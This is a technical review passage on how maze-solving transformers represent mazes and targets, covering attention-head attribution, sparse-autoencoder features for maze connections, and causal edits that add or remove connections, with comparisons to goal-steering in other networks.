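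### Measuring what a head adds to the answer

The researchers found these heads with direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into contributions from the model's parts. A logit is the score a transformer gives each token in its vocabulary when choosing the next one. It is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a fixed list of numbers for that token. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, so apart from a rescaling step called LayerNorm, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention head.

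For head h in layer l, Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculate

C(l,h) = average over examples of LayerNorm(R(l,h)) · (E(c) − r(c))

Here R(l,h) is the vector that the head adds, c is the correct next token, E(c) is that token's vector, and r(c) is the average of the vectors for all the other tokens. A high value means that the head pushes the model towards the correct token and away from the average alternative. As far as the researchers know, using this average as the reference isn't common practice.

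The choice of reference matters at forks. Suppose the vocabulary has 50 tokens, and a head adds 3 to the scores of both open neighbours of the current cell and nothing to any other token. The average over the 49 tokens other than the correct neighbour is 3/49, so the head's contribution to the correct neighbour is 3 − 3/49, or about 2.94. The wrong neighbour gets the same contribution, so the head looks very useful but doesn't help the model choose between the two. If the researchers had used the wrong neighbour as the reference, the contribution would have been 3 − 3 = 0, which is more informative for finding where the model makes its choice.

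The method also counts only what a head adds directly to the final vector. A head in an early layer may have a contribution near zero even if later heads depend on information it fetches. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is correlational. They used it to pick out heads worth examining and left ablations to future work. An ablation would switch a head off to see whether the model gets worse.

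### Three heads in hallway

The best-known of these is head 3 in layer 5, which the researchers named an adjacency head. The heads are numbered from zero, and if the layers are too, layer 5 is the last of hallway's six. While hallway generates the path, this head attends mostly to neighboring cells that have an open connection to the current one. The researchers plotted attention against the distance between cells for 200 examples from the middle of a path, measuring distance both in rows and columns and along the maze's corridors.

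The second plot shows some attention at distances of 3, 5 and other odd numbers because the head sometimes attends to a neighbouring cell behind a wall. The path around the wall always has an odd number of steps because, if we colour the grid like a chessboard, every step changes colour and neighbouring cells have opposite colours. The head's attention therefore follows the maze's connections closely but not perfectly.

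How a head can find a connected cell depends on which cell of the pair is listed first. In the text "(1,0) <--> (2,0) ;", the vector at (2,0) can include the information that its partner is (1,0), because (1,0) came earlier. When the path later reaches (1,0), an adjacency head could use that information to find (2,0). The vector at (1,0) in the list can't include its partner, which hasn't appeared yet, so when the path is at (2,0), the head needs another way to find (1,0), such as by its position in the list. The paper doesn't trace which earlier heads prepare the information in hallway. In later models, the researchers found that first-layer heads collect both cells at the semicolon.

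The adjacency head gives the hallway model the candidates for the next step. In a corridor, that is enough if the model can also identify the position it just left. At a fork or at the origin, more than one neighbour is still possible, and the head's attention pattern doesn't show that it favours the correct one. The probes found no clear map of the walls in hallway, so a head can evidently follow the maze's layout without such a map at PATH_START.

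Head 0 in the same layer attends to recent appearances of the current cell elsewhere in the text, mainly between the two markers around the target. Only one cell is written there, so a match between the markers can occur only when the current cell is the target. A natural guess is that the head helps hallway write PATH_END once it reaches the target, although the researchers don't claim this. They note that the head contributes nothing when the model has to write the origin after PATH_START, which makes sense because there is no current cell to match.

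The third head, head 2 in layer 1, is the most directly related to the target. It attends to the TARGET_END marker consistently across the single-token tasks. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare it to half of an induction head, a common mechanism in language models that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. They suggest that hallway has a version that works in reverse, in which this head would find the TARGET_END marker and a later head would retrieve the target from the token before it. The model could then use the target to choose a direction at forks and to recognise the end of the path.

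This is a hypothesis, and the attention pattern fits other explanations just as well. The target comes immediately before the marker, so a head in the first layer may already have copied it into the marker's vector, in which case head 2 could collect the target in one step. Or head 2 may do nothing useful, because attention weights must add up to one even when a head has no information to move, and in language models the weight then often falls on a marker or the first token. To decide between these explanations, the researchers could have replaced the vector that head 2 reads at TARGET_END with the corresponding vector from a maze with another target. If hallway then stopped at the other target or set off towards it, the head would be carrying the target.

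The workshop version of the paper by Ivanitskiy and colleagues calls the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary and says only that these heads may play a role in computing valid paths.

### The next step, layer by layer

For jirpy, the researchers used the Tuned Lens, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023 for reading a model's provisional prediction from the middle of the network. For each layer they fit a linear map that turns the vector after that layer into an estimate of the final vector:

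L_l(R_l(t)) ≈ R_final(t)

They then converted the estimate into probabilities for the next token, as the model does at the end. Using 50 rollouts, they added up the probability at each layer for the current cell's connected neighbours, and separately for all its neighbours on the grid, including those behind walls.

After the first layer, the vector contains a good deal of information about whether the next token will be a cell. After layer 2, it shifts towards connected neighbours over those behind walls, and later layers strengthen this preference. The wall probes also worked best at layer 2, so both methods suggest that jirpy identifies the connections in its early layers.

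The Tuned Lens result shows which moves the model treats as legal, but not how it chooses between connected neighbours. The correct next cell and the start of a dead end both count as connected, so a model with no information about the target's location could produce the same curve. The researchers could have applied the same lens only at forks and compared the probabilities of the correct and wrong branches at each layer. If the correct branch became more probable only in the last few layers, that would suggest that jirpy computes the choice when it reaches the fork. If it was already more probable at the first layer, the choice would probably have come from an earlier position in the text.

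A transformer first replaces each token with a learned vector, called an embedding. Both models also learn something about the grid at this step, since cells that are close together tend to have similar embeddings after training, although this holds only for short distances. This is probably because the two cells of a connection, and two successive cells of a path, are always neighbours. The order of the adjacency list is random, so the similarity doesn't come from connections appearing near each other in the text.

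Embeddings are the same for every maze, but they could still help the model head towards the target, or lead it to write a neighbouring cell on the other side of a wall. In the plan they wrote before the experiments (*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues took their early models' wall-jumping as a sign that the embeddings encode which cells are close together.

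### No published probe for the target or the path

As far as the published record shows, nobody has trained a probe for the target or the full path in hallway or jirpy. The team had planned a path probe and a goal-changing experiment, but the 2023 paper includes neither, and the poster lists giving the model a different goal as a next step. UnSearch's *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, a 2024 project proposal, still presents finding and redirecting goals in maze transformers as future work. The group's next paper, by Spies and colleagues, looked for causal evidence of world models in newer transformers.

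A probe for the path would be much more interesting than one for the target, because the model could have copied the target from the prompt. The best place for a path probe is the vector at the first cell of the written path, where jirpy has to choose a direction. The probe would have to predict cells several steps ahead better than one given only the origin, the target and their neighbours, since the ends of the path are easy to guess from those.

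### Changing the goal in other networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran the causal test for a target on a different kind of maze solver, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that takes the maze as an image and moves one step at a time. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

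About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues examined the channels with the cheese in different places and found eleven that activate where the cheese is. They then chose a location in one of these channels, set the number there to +5.5, and left the other 32,767 numbers at that layer unchanged. The network often went to the part of the maze that matched the altered number instead of to the real cheese.

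They also replaced the activity of all eleven channels with activity from other mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the network's preferred move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes, measured at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. As a control, they used mazes with the cheese in the same place, and the move changed in 11 percent. So most of the effect comes from the position of the cheese, though the channels also carry a little other information.

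The researchers could only partly control the network, and steering it to places far from its usual route to the top right corner was harder. To compare methods, they averaged the probability of each move along the direct route to a chosen square. On 13 by 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

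This is much stronger evidence than a head that looks at TARGET_END, because the researchers changed the network's internal record of the target and its behaviour changed accordingly. It was also easier to get, because a channel laid out like the maze shows where to make the change, while in a transformer each cell is a direction in a vector that someone first has to find. But the cheese is visible in the image, so its position is again given in the input, and the experiment doesn't show that the network holds a route to it. The network sees the maze afresh after every move, so it could reach the cheese by choosing one good move at a time. *Searching for Goals*, a later blog post, concludes that another reinforcement learning agent has goal-dependent reflexes that an experimenter can at least partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning towards a goal that can be redirected in the same way.

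Language models are closer in design to the maze transformers. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 64-layer coding model lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output identifies the task the model is about to start. When they copied this output into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the copied task in up to 96 percent of cases, using the right code for that language.

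Their more relevant finding for mazes is evidence that the model rereads its goal from the prompt as it goes instead of carrying it along. A transformer can pass information to a later token only through attention, and each such step moves the information up a layer. The goal becomes readable in words only after layer 40, which leaves 24 layers and so at most 24 steps, yet the researchers routinely saw it persist for more than 30 tokens. To test whether the model was rereading the goal, they changed only what a broader set of 250 goal heads read in the task list. The model switched to the other task about 94 percent of the time.

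A maze transformer could treat its target in the same way. The target stays in the prompt, so the model can look it up at each step and doesn't need to store it at PATH_START. A head that keeps attending to TARGET_END would be consistent with this, but the similarity doesn't prove that hallway works this way. The missing experiment should still allow for this possibility, because changing the target in one vector might have no lasting effect if the model reads the original again at the next step.

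Sen Sharma and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with ablations. Preventing the 122 heads from attending to the tasks hardly affected the model's performance, because other heads took over. Performance fell sharply only when they did this to the 250. So if switching off head 2 in layer 1 of hallway changed nothing, that head might still be one of several that fetch the target. The goals in these experiments are tasks spelled out in the prompt, so they correspond to a maze's target rather than its route.

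### What next-token training rewards

The gap between jirpy's first step and its later ones makes sense given how these models learn. During training, the model predicts each token of the path with all the correct earlier cells in front of it. The quantity it minimises is

loss = −Σ log P(next token | all tokens so far)

On a path with twelve steps, nine in corridors and three at two-way forks, a model that follows corridors perfectly and chooses at random at the forks predicts 10.5 of 12 tokens correctly on average, or 87.5 percent, but completes only one path in eight. Its loss is 3 × log 2, about 2.1. A model that guesses among 50 tokens at every step has a loss of 12 × log 50, about 46.9. Learning to follow corridors therefore removes about 96 percent of the loss, leaving only about 4 percent that depends on choosing the right branch.

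Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* that this kind of training doesn't explicitly encourage planning several steps ahead. They tried an alternative, MLM-U, which hides a random part of the text and has the model predict it from the rest. The hidden share varies from almost nothing to almost everything, so the model often has to predict a cell in the middle of the path without seeing the cells before it, and can't do this by following a corridor from the previous cell.

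They trained models with 8 million parameters on 100,000 RDFS mazes of each size and tested them on 2,000 new ones. The figures are the percentage of paths that were exactly correct:

| Training | 5 by 5 | 10 by 10 | 15 by 15 | 20 by 20 | 30 by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| MLM-U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

The difference is very large, and both models produce the path one cell at a time from the start, so the way they write their answers doesn't explain it. On the 10 by 10 mazes, the next-token model got 46.0 percent of individual cells right and 45.2 percent of whole paths. The failed paths must therefore have had almost no cells in the right place, as you would expect if they went wrong near the beginning.

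The comparison doesn't completely isolate the training objective, because the MLM-U models had a separate encoder for reading the maze, while the next-token models were decoder-only. Nolte and colleagues also tried next-token training with the encoder on 10 by 10 mazes, and it did worse, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain the result. The amount of data is probably more important. The models went through the same 100,000 mazes up to 3,000 times, and the next-token model fit its 10 by 10 training mazes much better than new ones. Jirpy, which has slightly more parameters, was trained on five million mazes and reached 82.4 percent on the 6 by 6 grid with ordinary next-token training. Next-token training can evidently teach a model to choose well at forks, at least in small mazes and with enough examples.

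Nolte and colleagues tested their models' behaviour but didn't examine their internals. A model that can fill in the seventh cell of a path without seeing the first six must be able to compute that cell from the maze alone. Such a model would be an especially good candidate for a path probe, because it might still compute each cell only when it has to output that cell.

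## Connections stored at semicolons: the Stan and Terry models

The wall probes on jirpy tested whether a single vector, at the last token before the answer, encoded the whole maze. In a December 2024 paper (revised March 2025), Spies and colleagues reported that two new models store the maze's connections earlier in the text, spread over many vectors. The first layer writes a record of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Like the wall probe results, this is evidence about storage, not planning, but it shows in some detail how a transformer turns a list of connections into something it could search.

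### Two better solvers

The researchers trained many transformers and chose the best one for each of two ways of encoding a token's position. They nicknamed these models Stan and Terry.

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Numbers in the residual stream vector | 512 | 512 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
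| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Stan has 262,144 (512 × 512) more parameters than Terry. This is the size of a table that only Stan has, which holds one learned vector for each of 512 positions. Stan adds each position's vector to the token there, so each position has to be learned separately. Terry uses rotary encoding instead. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one to determine where to attend, and rotary encoding rotates both vectors by an angle that grows with position. The comparison then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, so "three tokens back" works the same way at position 8 as at position 108.

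Both models trained on "fully connected" 5 by 5 mazes and "sparsely connected" 6 by 6 mazes, placed within a 7 by 7 grid so that training covered every cell token. The code in understanding-search's *docs for maze-dataset v1.3.2*, the maze library's documentation, labels a maze "fully connected" when the generator has reached every cell, even if walls remain. These 5 by 5 mazes therefore have 24 connections each. A sparse 6 by 6 maze leaves some cells out, so it has fewer than the 35 connections it would have if the generator had reached every cell.

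### One connection in the first layer

Suppose the adjacency list contains this connection:

```
(4,4) <--> (4,5) ;
```

The coordinate (4,5) is one token before the semicolon, and (4,4) is three tokens before it. The connectivity heads are the first-layer heads that attend from the semicolon to one or both of these positions. They are three of the eight first-layer heads in Stan (heads 3, 5 and 7) and all four first-layer heads in Terry.

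Where a head attends is only half of what it does. The other half is what it copies, which depends on its output-value matrix, W_OV. If the head gives weight a_j to position j, and x_j is the vector there, it adds this to the vector at the semicolon:

Σ a_j · W_OV x_j

The matrix W_OV determines which parts of x_j the head passes on and in what form. In the first layer, x_j is close to the token's embedding because no earlier layer has changed it. Spies and colleagues could therefore multiply W_OV by each cell's embedding to see what the head would write if it attended to that cell, without running the model on any mazes.

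Drawn on the grid, the lengths of the resulting vectors form a chessboard pattern for Stan. Head 3 writes long vectors for even cells, whose coordinates add up to an even number, such as (4,4), and short ones for the rest. Heads 5 and 7 do the opposite and mainly copy odd cells, such as (4,5). Neighbouring cells always have opposite parity, so every connection has one even cell for head 3 and one odd cell for heads 5 and 7. Head 7 usually copies the odd cell. Head 5 more often splits its attention between both cells, and sometimes copies the odd cell in place of head 7.

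The weights also show how head 3 finds the right cell. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each vector that enters Stan's first layer is a token embedding plus a position embedding, so the score that the head gives to position j from a semicolon at position i is a sum:

score = q(;) · k(cell) + q(position i) · k(position j) + two mixed terms

Here q and k are the query and key for each part. The position term is high only at every fourth position, where the semicolons fall, and only for the tokens one and three places back, which are the two cells of the connection. The token term is high for even cells, so it selects one of the two by parity.

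Because the heads divide the cells by parity, a connection leaves nearly the same vector at the semicolon whichever cell is listed first, a useful consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. Head 3 copies (4,4) and head 7 copies (4,5) whether the list gives (4,4) <--> (4,5) or (4,5) <--> (4,4). If one head instead always copied the cell one token back and another the cell three tokens back, the two orders would leave different vectors, because each head has its own W_OV. The researchers later isolated a feature for this connection in Stan, and the examples that activate it most strongly include both orders.

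Terry's heads are harder to describe. They seem to specialise in even or odd cells within particular regions of the grid, and the pattern is much fainter.

Stan's scheme also breaks down in long lists. In a full 6 by 6 maze, the semicolons run up to position 140, but after position 100 Stan's heads attend five and seven tokens back instead of one and three. Roughly the last ten semicolons therefore collect the two cells of the previous connection rather than their own. The paper doesn't explain why this happens at 100, but the training mazes may be the cause. The last semicolon in a 5 by 5 maze is at position 96. If the sparse 6 by 6 mazes had no more than about 25 connections, Stan's training data contained no semicolons beyond position 100. This explanation fits with Stan's failure on mazes with more connections than those it was trained on.

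### Separating the vector into features

By the end of the first layer, the vector at the semicolon contains the semicolon's embedding, some positional information, the output of all the attention heads and the MLP's output. To separate these, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's residual stream at that point.

The method assumes that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, with each feature as a direction and only a few active at once. This idea is called superposition. An SAE tries to recover the directions by rewriting each vector x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

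z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The list z contains the activation of each feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function f is typically a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros. The first term of the loss penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises the sum of the activations, so the SAE learns to use few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

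The SAEs for Stan and Terry had an expansion factor of 4, so they had 2,048 features for a vector of 512 numbers. On average, 20.9 features were active at a time for Terry and 28.4 for Stan, a little over one percent of the total.

To check that the SAEs had kept the important information, the researchers replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction and let the model carry on. As a comparison, they replaced it with zeros. The average error per token was:

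| | Unchanged | SAE reconstruction | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terry | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.52 |
| Stan | 6.35 | 6.35 | 8.61 |

This check is reasonable for Stan but weak for Terry. Replacing the vectors with zeros removes all of the model's information about the maze, yet Terry's error rises by only 4 percent, so the average error could easily hide smaller losses of information. The errors also look strangely high. If they are ordinary log losses, guessing uniformly among the 60 or so tokens in the vocabulary would give about 4.1. Most of the average probably comes from tokens that the models never learned to predict, such as those in the randomly ordered adjacency list. The error on path tokens alone would have been more informative.

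Even a very good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four recent types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, three types still recovered almost none, while the fourth recovered 99.9 percent. These percentages don't carry over to mazes, because none of the four is the plain ReLU type with the loss above, and their dictionaries were 32 times as large as the vectors, compared with four times here. But the general warning still applies, so the case for Stan's and Terry's features has to rest on evidence other than reconstruction.

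### Which feature stands for which connection

An SAE produces numbered features without labels. The researchers first tried to label them by looking for features that differed between mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not others. Adding a connection can change the path, which also changes features related to the path.

They then switched to decision trees, which classify an example with a series of threshold questions, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. For each connection, they trained a tree on 10,000 examples, half of them positive, to tell from the SAE features at a semicolon whether that connection had just appeared. They could then see which features the tree used.

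In Terry, one feature is almost always enough to represent a connection. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, the trees used two features for each connection: one specific to that connection, and feature 1422, which is shared by all of them and seems to be a generic semicolon feature. Spies and colleagues call this a compositional code. They found the same arrangement when they trained a second SAE on Stan, so it isn't an artifact of a single SAE training run. But there is only one Stan and one Terry, and the models differ in their number of heads as well as in how they encode position, so the result is weak evidence that learned positions cause compositional codes.

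The trees' accuracy is easier to interpret than that of the wall probes, because guessing gets exactly half of the balanced examples right. But a high score doesn't quite prove that a feature stands for a connection. A feature might record only that (4,4) was one of the two cells. A 6 by 6 grid has 60 possible connections, and (4,4) belongs to four of them, so the feature would be active for the right connection and for 3 of the other 59. If the negative examples cover the other connections evenly, a tree that used this feature would be right about 97.5 percent of the time, so only the last few percentage points of accuracy can distinguish a feature that records the connection from one that records a single cell.

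The researchers mention that a connection's feature is almost always exactly zero at the semicolons of other connections. This helps, but their comparison with the attention heads is better evidence.

### Comparing the features with the heads

If the connectivity heads build the record of a connection, the vector they write should point in the same direction as the SAE feature for it. For Stan, the researchers calculated the vector that the heads would write for each connection:

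v(edge) = Σ a(h,c) · W_OV(h) t(c), summed over heads 3, 5 and 7 and the two cells c

Here t(c) is the embedding of cell c, and a(h,c) is head h's average attention to c over 100 examples. They compared v(edge) with the SAE's direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The agreement in Stan was excellent only after the researchers combined the specific feature with the generic one, giving the generic one a coefficient of −0.6. They chose that value because it produced the highest similarity. Choosing it this way does little harm here, though fitting a number to the desired result is usually a bad sign. They subtracted the same vector for every connection, which can't create a match between one particular connection and one particular feature.

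The minus sign is odd because feature activations can't be negative. When both features are active at a semicolon, the SAE adds the generic direction, yet subtracting it improves the match. Perhaps each specific direction includes a component that all semicolons share and that doesn't come from the two cells, and subtracting the generic feature removes it. The two features could still work together, but they wouldn't separate neatly into "semicolon" and "connection".

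The comparison of directions is still the strongest evidence that the SAE found something real. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with randomly chosen feature directions did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, for example. Random directions would fail the comparison of directions, because two random 512-dimensional vectors have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 in magnitude, and the best match among 2,048 of them would normally be below 0.2.

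For the second check, the researchers replaced one head's output at the semicolon after a given connection with that head's average output from examples without the connection. They then measured the effect on the connection's feature over 500 examples. This avoids two weaknesses of the cosine comparison. The SAE's input is the vector after the MLP, which may have altered the heads' output, and a feature can depend on a head without pointing in exactly the same direction.

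In Stan, replacing a head mostly affected features for the cells that the head copies, with the same chessboard pattern as before. In Terry, the replacements had clear effects, but the researchers found no clear pattern in them. They scaled each head's results so that its largest effect was 100 percent. This makes each head's pattern easy to see but hides whether one head matters much more than another.

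Terry has simpler features than Stan but messier attention heads. We know that its first layer produces a clean record of each connection, but not what each of the four heads contributes. The claim that the feature and head analyses agree rests mainly on evidence from Stan.

The match in Stan also means that the direction of a "connection feature" is largely the sum of two copied cells. An SAE would tend to merge these cells into one feature even if the model simply stored them side by side, because merging reduces the sparsity penalty. If the two cells contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1, two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single feature that points between them adds only √2, or about 1.41. With 2,048 features available for 60 possible connections, there is plenty of room for one feature per connection, and the ReLU can set a threshold so that each feature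 is active only when both cells are present. Finding one feature per connection is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model itself treats a connection as a unit.

### Do SAEs avoid the assumptions of probes?

Spies and colleagues argue that a linear probe finds directions for facts that researchers chose in advance, while an SAE discovers the features a model uses. This is partly right. The SAEs had no labels for connections and could have produced 2,048 features that matched no connection, whereas a probe trained on labels will always return some direction for the label.

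But the decision trees reintroduce labels. The researchers chose to test for connections, one at a time, at the semicolon that follows each, and kept the features that identified them. Most features in both models are of another type, more spread out and harder to interpret, which the researchers suggest a stronger sparsity penalty might suppress. If the model used units other than connections, they would probably be among the unlabeled features.

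According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), each type of SAE assumes that concepts are arranged in a particular way and can miss those that are not. A ReLU SAE assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise notes that SAEs implicitly treat concepts as directions. These assumptions are probably harmless for connections at semicolons, since a threshold on the sum of two cells is a flat boundary. They could matter for something that varies by degrees, such as the distance to the target, which an SAE might split into many features.

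In Terry, the difference between the two methods almost disappears. A tree with one question asks whether a single feature is above a threshold t. With a ReLU SAE and a positive t, that means

w · x + b > t

where w and b are the feature's encoder weights and bias. This is a linear probe. A probe trained directly on the same vectors could do at least as well, so the SAE wasn't necessary for detecting connections in Terry. Its advantage, if it has one, is in finding a direction that works when researchers change the activations.

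Spies and colleagues give the same explanation for why earlier attempts to edit walls with probe directions failed. They suggest that in a model with learned positions, such as Stan, a single probe direction would mix the specific feature with the generic semicolon feature, so editing along it would disturb both. This is plausible, but they don't report training linear probes on Stan or Terry to test it. If it is correct, edits with probe directions should work in Terry and fail in Stan.

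### A Sudoku model with different units

Choosing the wrong unit can make a good representation look poor. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to write out Sudoku solutions. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 by 3 box of a 9 by 9 grid must contain each digit once. The model solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles. Each clue in the prompt is one token that gives a cell and its digit, and a marker follows the last clue, much like PATH_START in a maze.

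The researchers trained linear probes at this marker for three kinds of facts. They used 81 probes to predict which digit each cell contained, and accuracy levelled off at 80 percent. Another 729 probes predicted whether a given digit could still go in a given cell, and in layers 4 to 6 they were right about all nine digits at once. The last 243 probes predicted whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box, and they were also perfect from the middle layers on.

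Someone who had tried only the first set would have concluded that the model represented the board only moderately well, even though the prompt states the digits directly. At the marker, the model has kept the facts it needs for the next move. To rule out a 5 in a cell, it needs the information that the row contains a 5, but not the position of that 5.

The geometry of the probes supports this. Suppose the model stores the presence of a digit in each row, column and box along separate perpendicular directions of equal length. A digit can go in an empty cell if it is missing from all three, so the probe for the cell should point along

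−(row + column + box)

Two cells that share only a row have one of three terms in common, which gives a cosine similarity of 1/3. Two cells that share a row and a box have two in common, which gives 2/3. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and the similarity was close to zero for cells that shared nothing.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also changed the activations at positions where the model was about to fill a cell. They altered the three directions so that the digit seemed to be in the row, column and box already, and the model's top choice changed in 99 percent of cases. The same edit changed the top choice almost as often in the first layers, where the probes suggest that this representation hasn't formed yet, so the size of the effect is better evidence than how often the choice changed. The score of the original choice fell by about 25 points at layer 4, compared with 9 to 15 points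 in the first three layers tested. The researchers note that they used only one way of editing and one model.

Jirpy's wall probes may have had the same problem as the cell probes in Sudoku. Each tested for a wall on one side of one cell, but a model might instead represent whole corridors, or which branch each cell belongs to. The SAEs on Stan and Terry don't settle this, because they were applied to the residual stream after only one layer, when the models could hardly have built a unit larger than a connection. The Sudoku model's representations were organised by rows, columns and boxes only at layer 4, so later layers are the natural place to look for any larger units in maze models.

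### A map or a rewritten prompt?

Spies and colleagues describe the stored connections as a world model, but a sceptic could call them just a more compact copy of the prompt. The first layer takes the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), which the prompt spreads across three tokens, and encodes it in a single vector. No vector the researchers examined encodes the whole maze, or that two connections belong to the same corridor, or that a branch is a dead end.

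The stored connections could count as a map even though they form a list. Navigation software can store roads as a list of segments with a junction at each end, and most people would still call that a map. But by this standard the prompt is also a map, since it contains the complete structure of the maze and the model uses it. To count as an internal map, the stored connections should be better suited to finding a route than the text they came from.

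Stan, at least, stores connections at the semicolons. In the text, a connection is harder to look up from one end than from the other, but the vector at the semicolon contains both cells and is nearly the same whichever came first. Connections that share a cell also have similar vectors. If the cells contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length, the vectors for two connections have a cosine similarity of 1/2 when they share one cell and 0 when they share none. When the path reaches (4,4), a head in a later layer could find every semicolon whose vector contains (4,4) and read off the cell at the other end. The adjacency head in hallway must do something like this lookup, although nobody has traced the whole process in Stan or Terry.

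This makes the stored connections a good index for a search, but storing them doesn't involve any searching. To determine whether a branch leads to the target, the model still has to follow the connections from one to the next, either in the remaining five layers or while it writes the path.

Stan's mistake in long lists is perhaps the best reason to call the stored connections a representation, because it shows that they can be wrong about the maze. The prompt defines the maze, and after position 100 Stan's stored connections no longer match the prompt. Researchers can create the same kind of mismatch on purpose by changing a stored connection but not the prompt, then check which of the two the path follows.

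## Adding and removing connections inside the model

Spies and colleagues changed the stored connections in Terry and Stan, but not the prompt, to test which of the two the path follows. Both models sometimes wrote the path that fitted the altered connections, even when it crossed a wall in the prompt. This is the best causal evidence so far that maze transformers use an internal map, though it is stronger for adding connections than for removing them.

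### Opening a passage between (1,2) and (1,3)

In the paper's example, feature 250 of Terry's sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the connection between cells (1,2) and (1,3). The researchers took a maze with a wall between these cells and ran it through Terry's first layer. They then replaced the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, with feature 250 switched on. Terry ran its other five layers as usual and wrote its path.

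Changing one feature moves the reconstructed vector along that feature's direction:

x̂(edited) = x̂ + (z_new − z_old) · d

Here x̂ is the ordinary reconstruction, d is the direction of feature 250, and z_old and z_new are the feature's activations before and after the edit.

With the ordinary SAE reconstruction, Terry produced the same path as it did without an SAE. With feature 250 switched on, its path changed as if the passage existed. The first run is a control. An SAE never copies a vector perfectly, so copying errors could otherwise have explained the change.

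To add a connection that wasn't in the prompt, the researchers switched on its feature at every semicolon in the list, because the connection had no semicolon of its own. They set the feature to the highest value they had observed for it in a small dataset. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero at every semicolon. Setting it to zero only at the connection's own semicolon had nearly the same effect, because the feature is almost always zero at the others.

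They also tried switching every feature on at a fixed value of 10, which mostly worked less well. They conclude that the models are sensitive to a feature's size as well as whether it is on. Figures elsewhere in the appendix suggest why 10 was a poor choice. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the highest activation shown is 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan. If other connections are similar, a value of 10 is more than twice what Terry's later layers normally receive and slightly less than Stan's maximum.

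The appendix describes the main edits a little differently from the main text, as activations calculated from the modified input. This would mean running the model on the maze with the extra connection and recording the feature's value. Either method would keep each feature within its normal range, unlike setting it to a fixed value of 10.

### Which mazes can test an edit

The researchers made these edits on 200 examples for each connection feature and counted only examples the model had solved correctly before the edit. An edit succeeded if the model then acted according to the altered maze.

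Opening a wall usually leaves the shortest path unchanged, so how much a success rate tells us depends on the choice of mazes. The 3 by 3 maze from the first section has four walls between neighbouring cells and 36 possible pairs of endpoints, which makes 144 combinations. Opening the wall shortens the route in only 23 of them, or 16 percent. On a random sample of such cases, a model that ignored the edit would appear to succeed most of the time. Stan's success rate for added connections is far lower, at 35 percent, so the researchers probably tested mazes in which the correct path changed.

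Removing a connection is harder to test. In a loop-free maze, every connection on the path is essential. Removing the one between (0,1) and (1,1) in the 3 by 3 maze splits the maze in two and leaves no path between the two parts. Removing a connection that isn't on the path doesn't change the correct answer. A useful test therefore has to start with a maze that has at least one loop, so that another route remains after the removal.

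Spies and colleagues seem to have done this by adding a connection to the prompt and then trying to remove it inside the model, since they describe the removal examples as containing an "additional connection". In the 3 by 3 maze, the route from (2,1) to (2,2) normally takes seven steps, but only one if we open the wall between them. To test addition, we give the model the original maze, switch on the feature for the missing connection and look for the one-step route. To test removal, we give it the maze with the wall open, switch the feature off and look for the seven-step route.

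### Results in Terry and Stan

| | Terry | Stan |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a connection | more successful than removing | 35% |
| Removing a connection | less successful than adding | always fails |

The paper plots Terry's success rates as bars without giving the numbers in the text, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because a 6 by 6 grid has 60 possible connections and 200 examples for each would make 12,000 edits. However, the researchers counted only the edits where the model had first found the right path. A bigger limitation is that the result comes from a single trained model.

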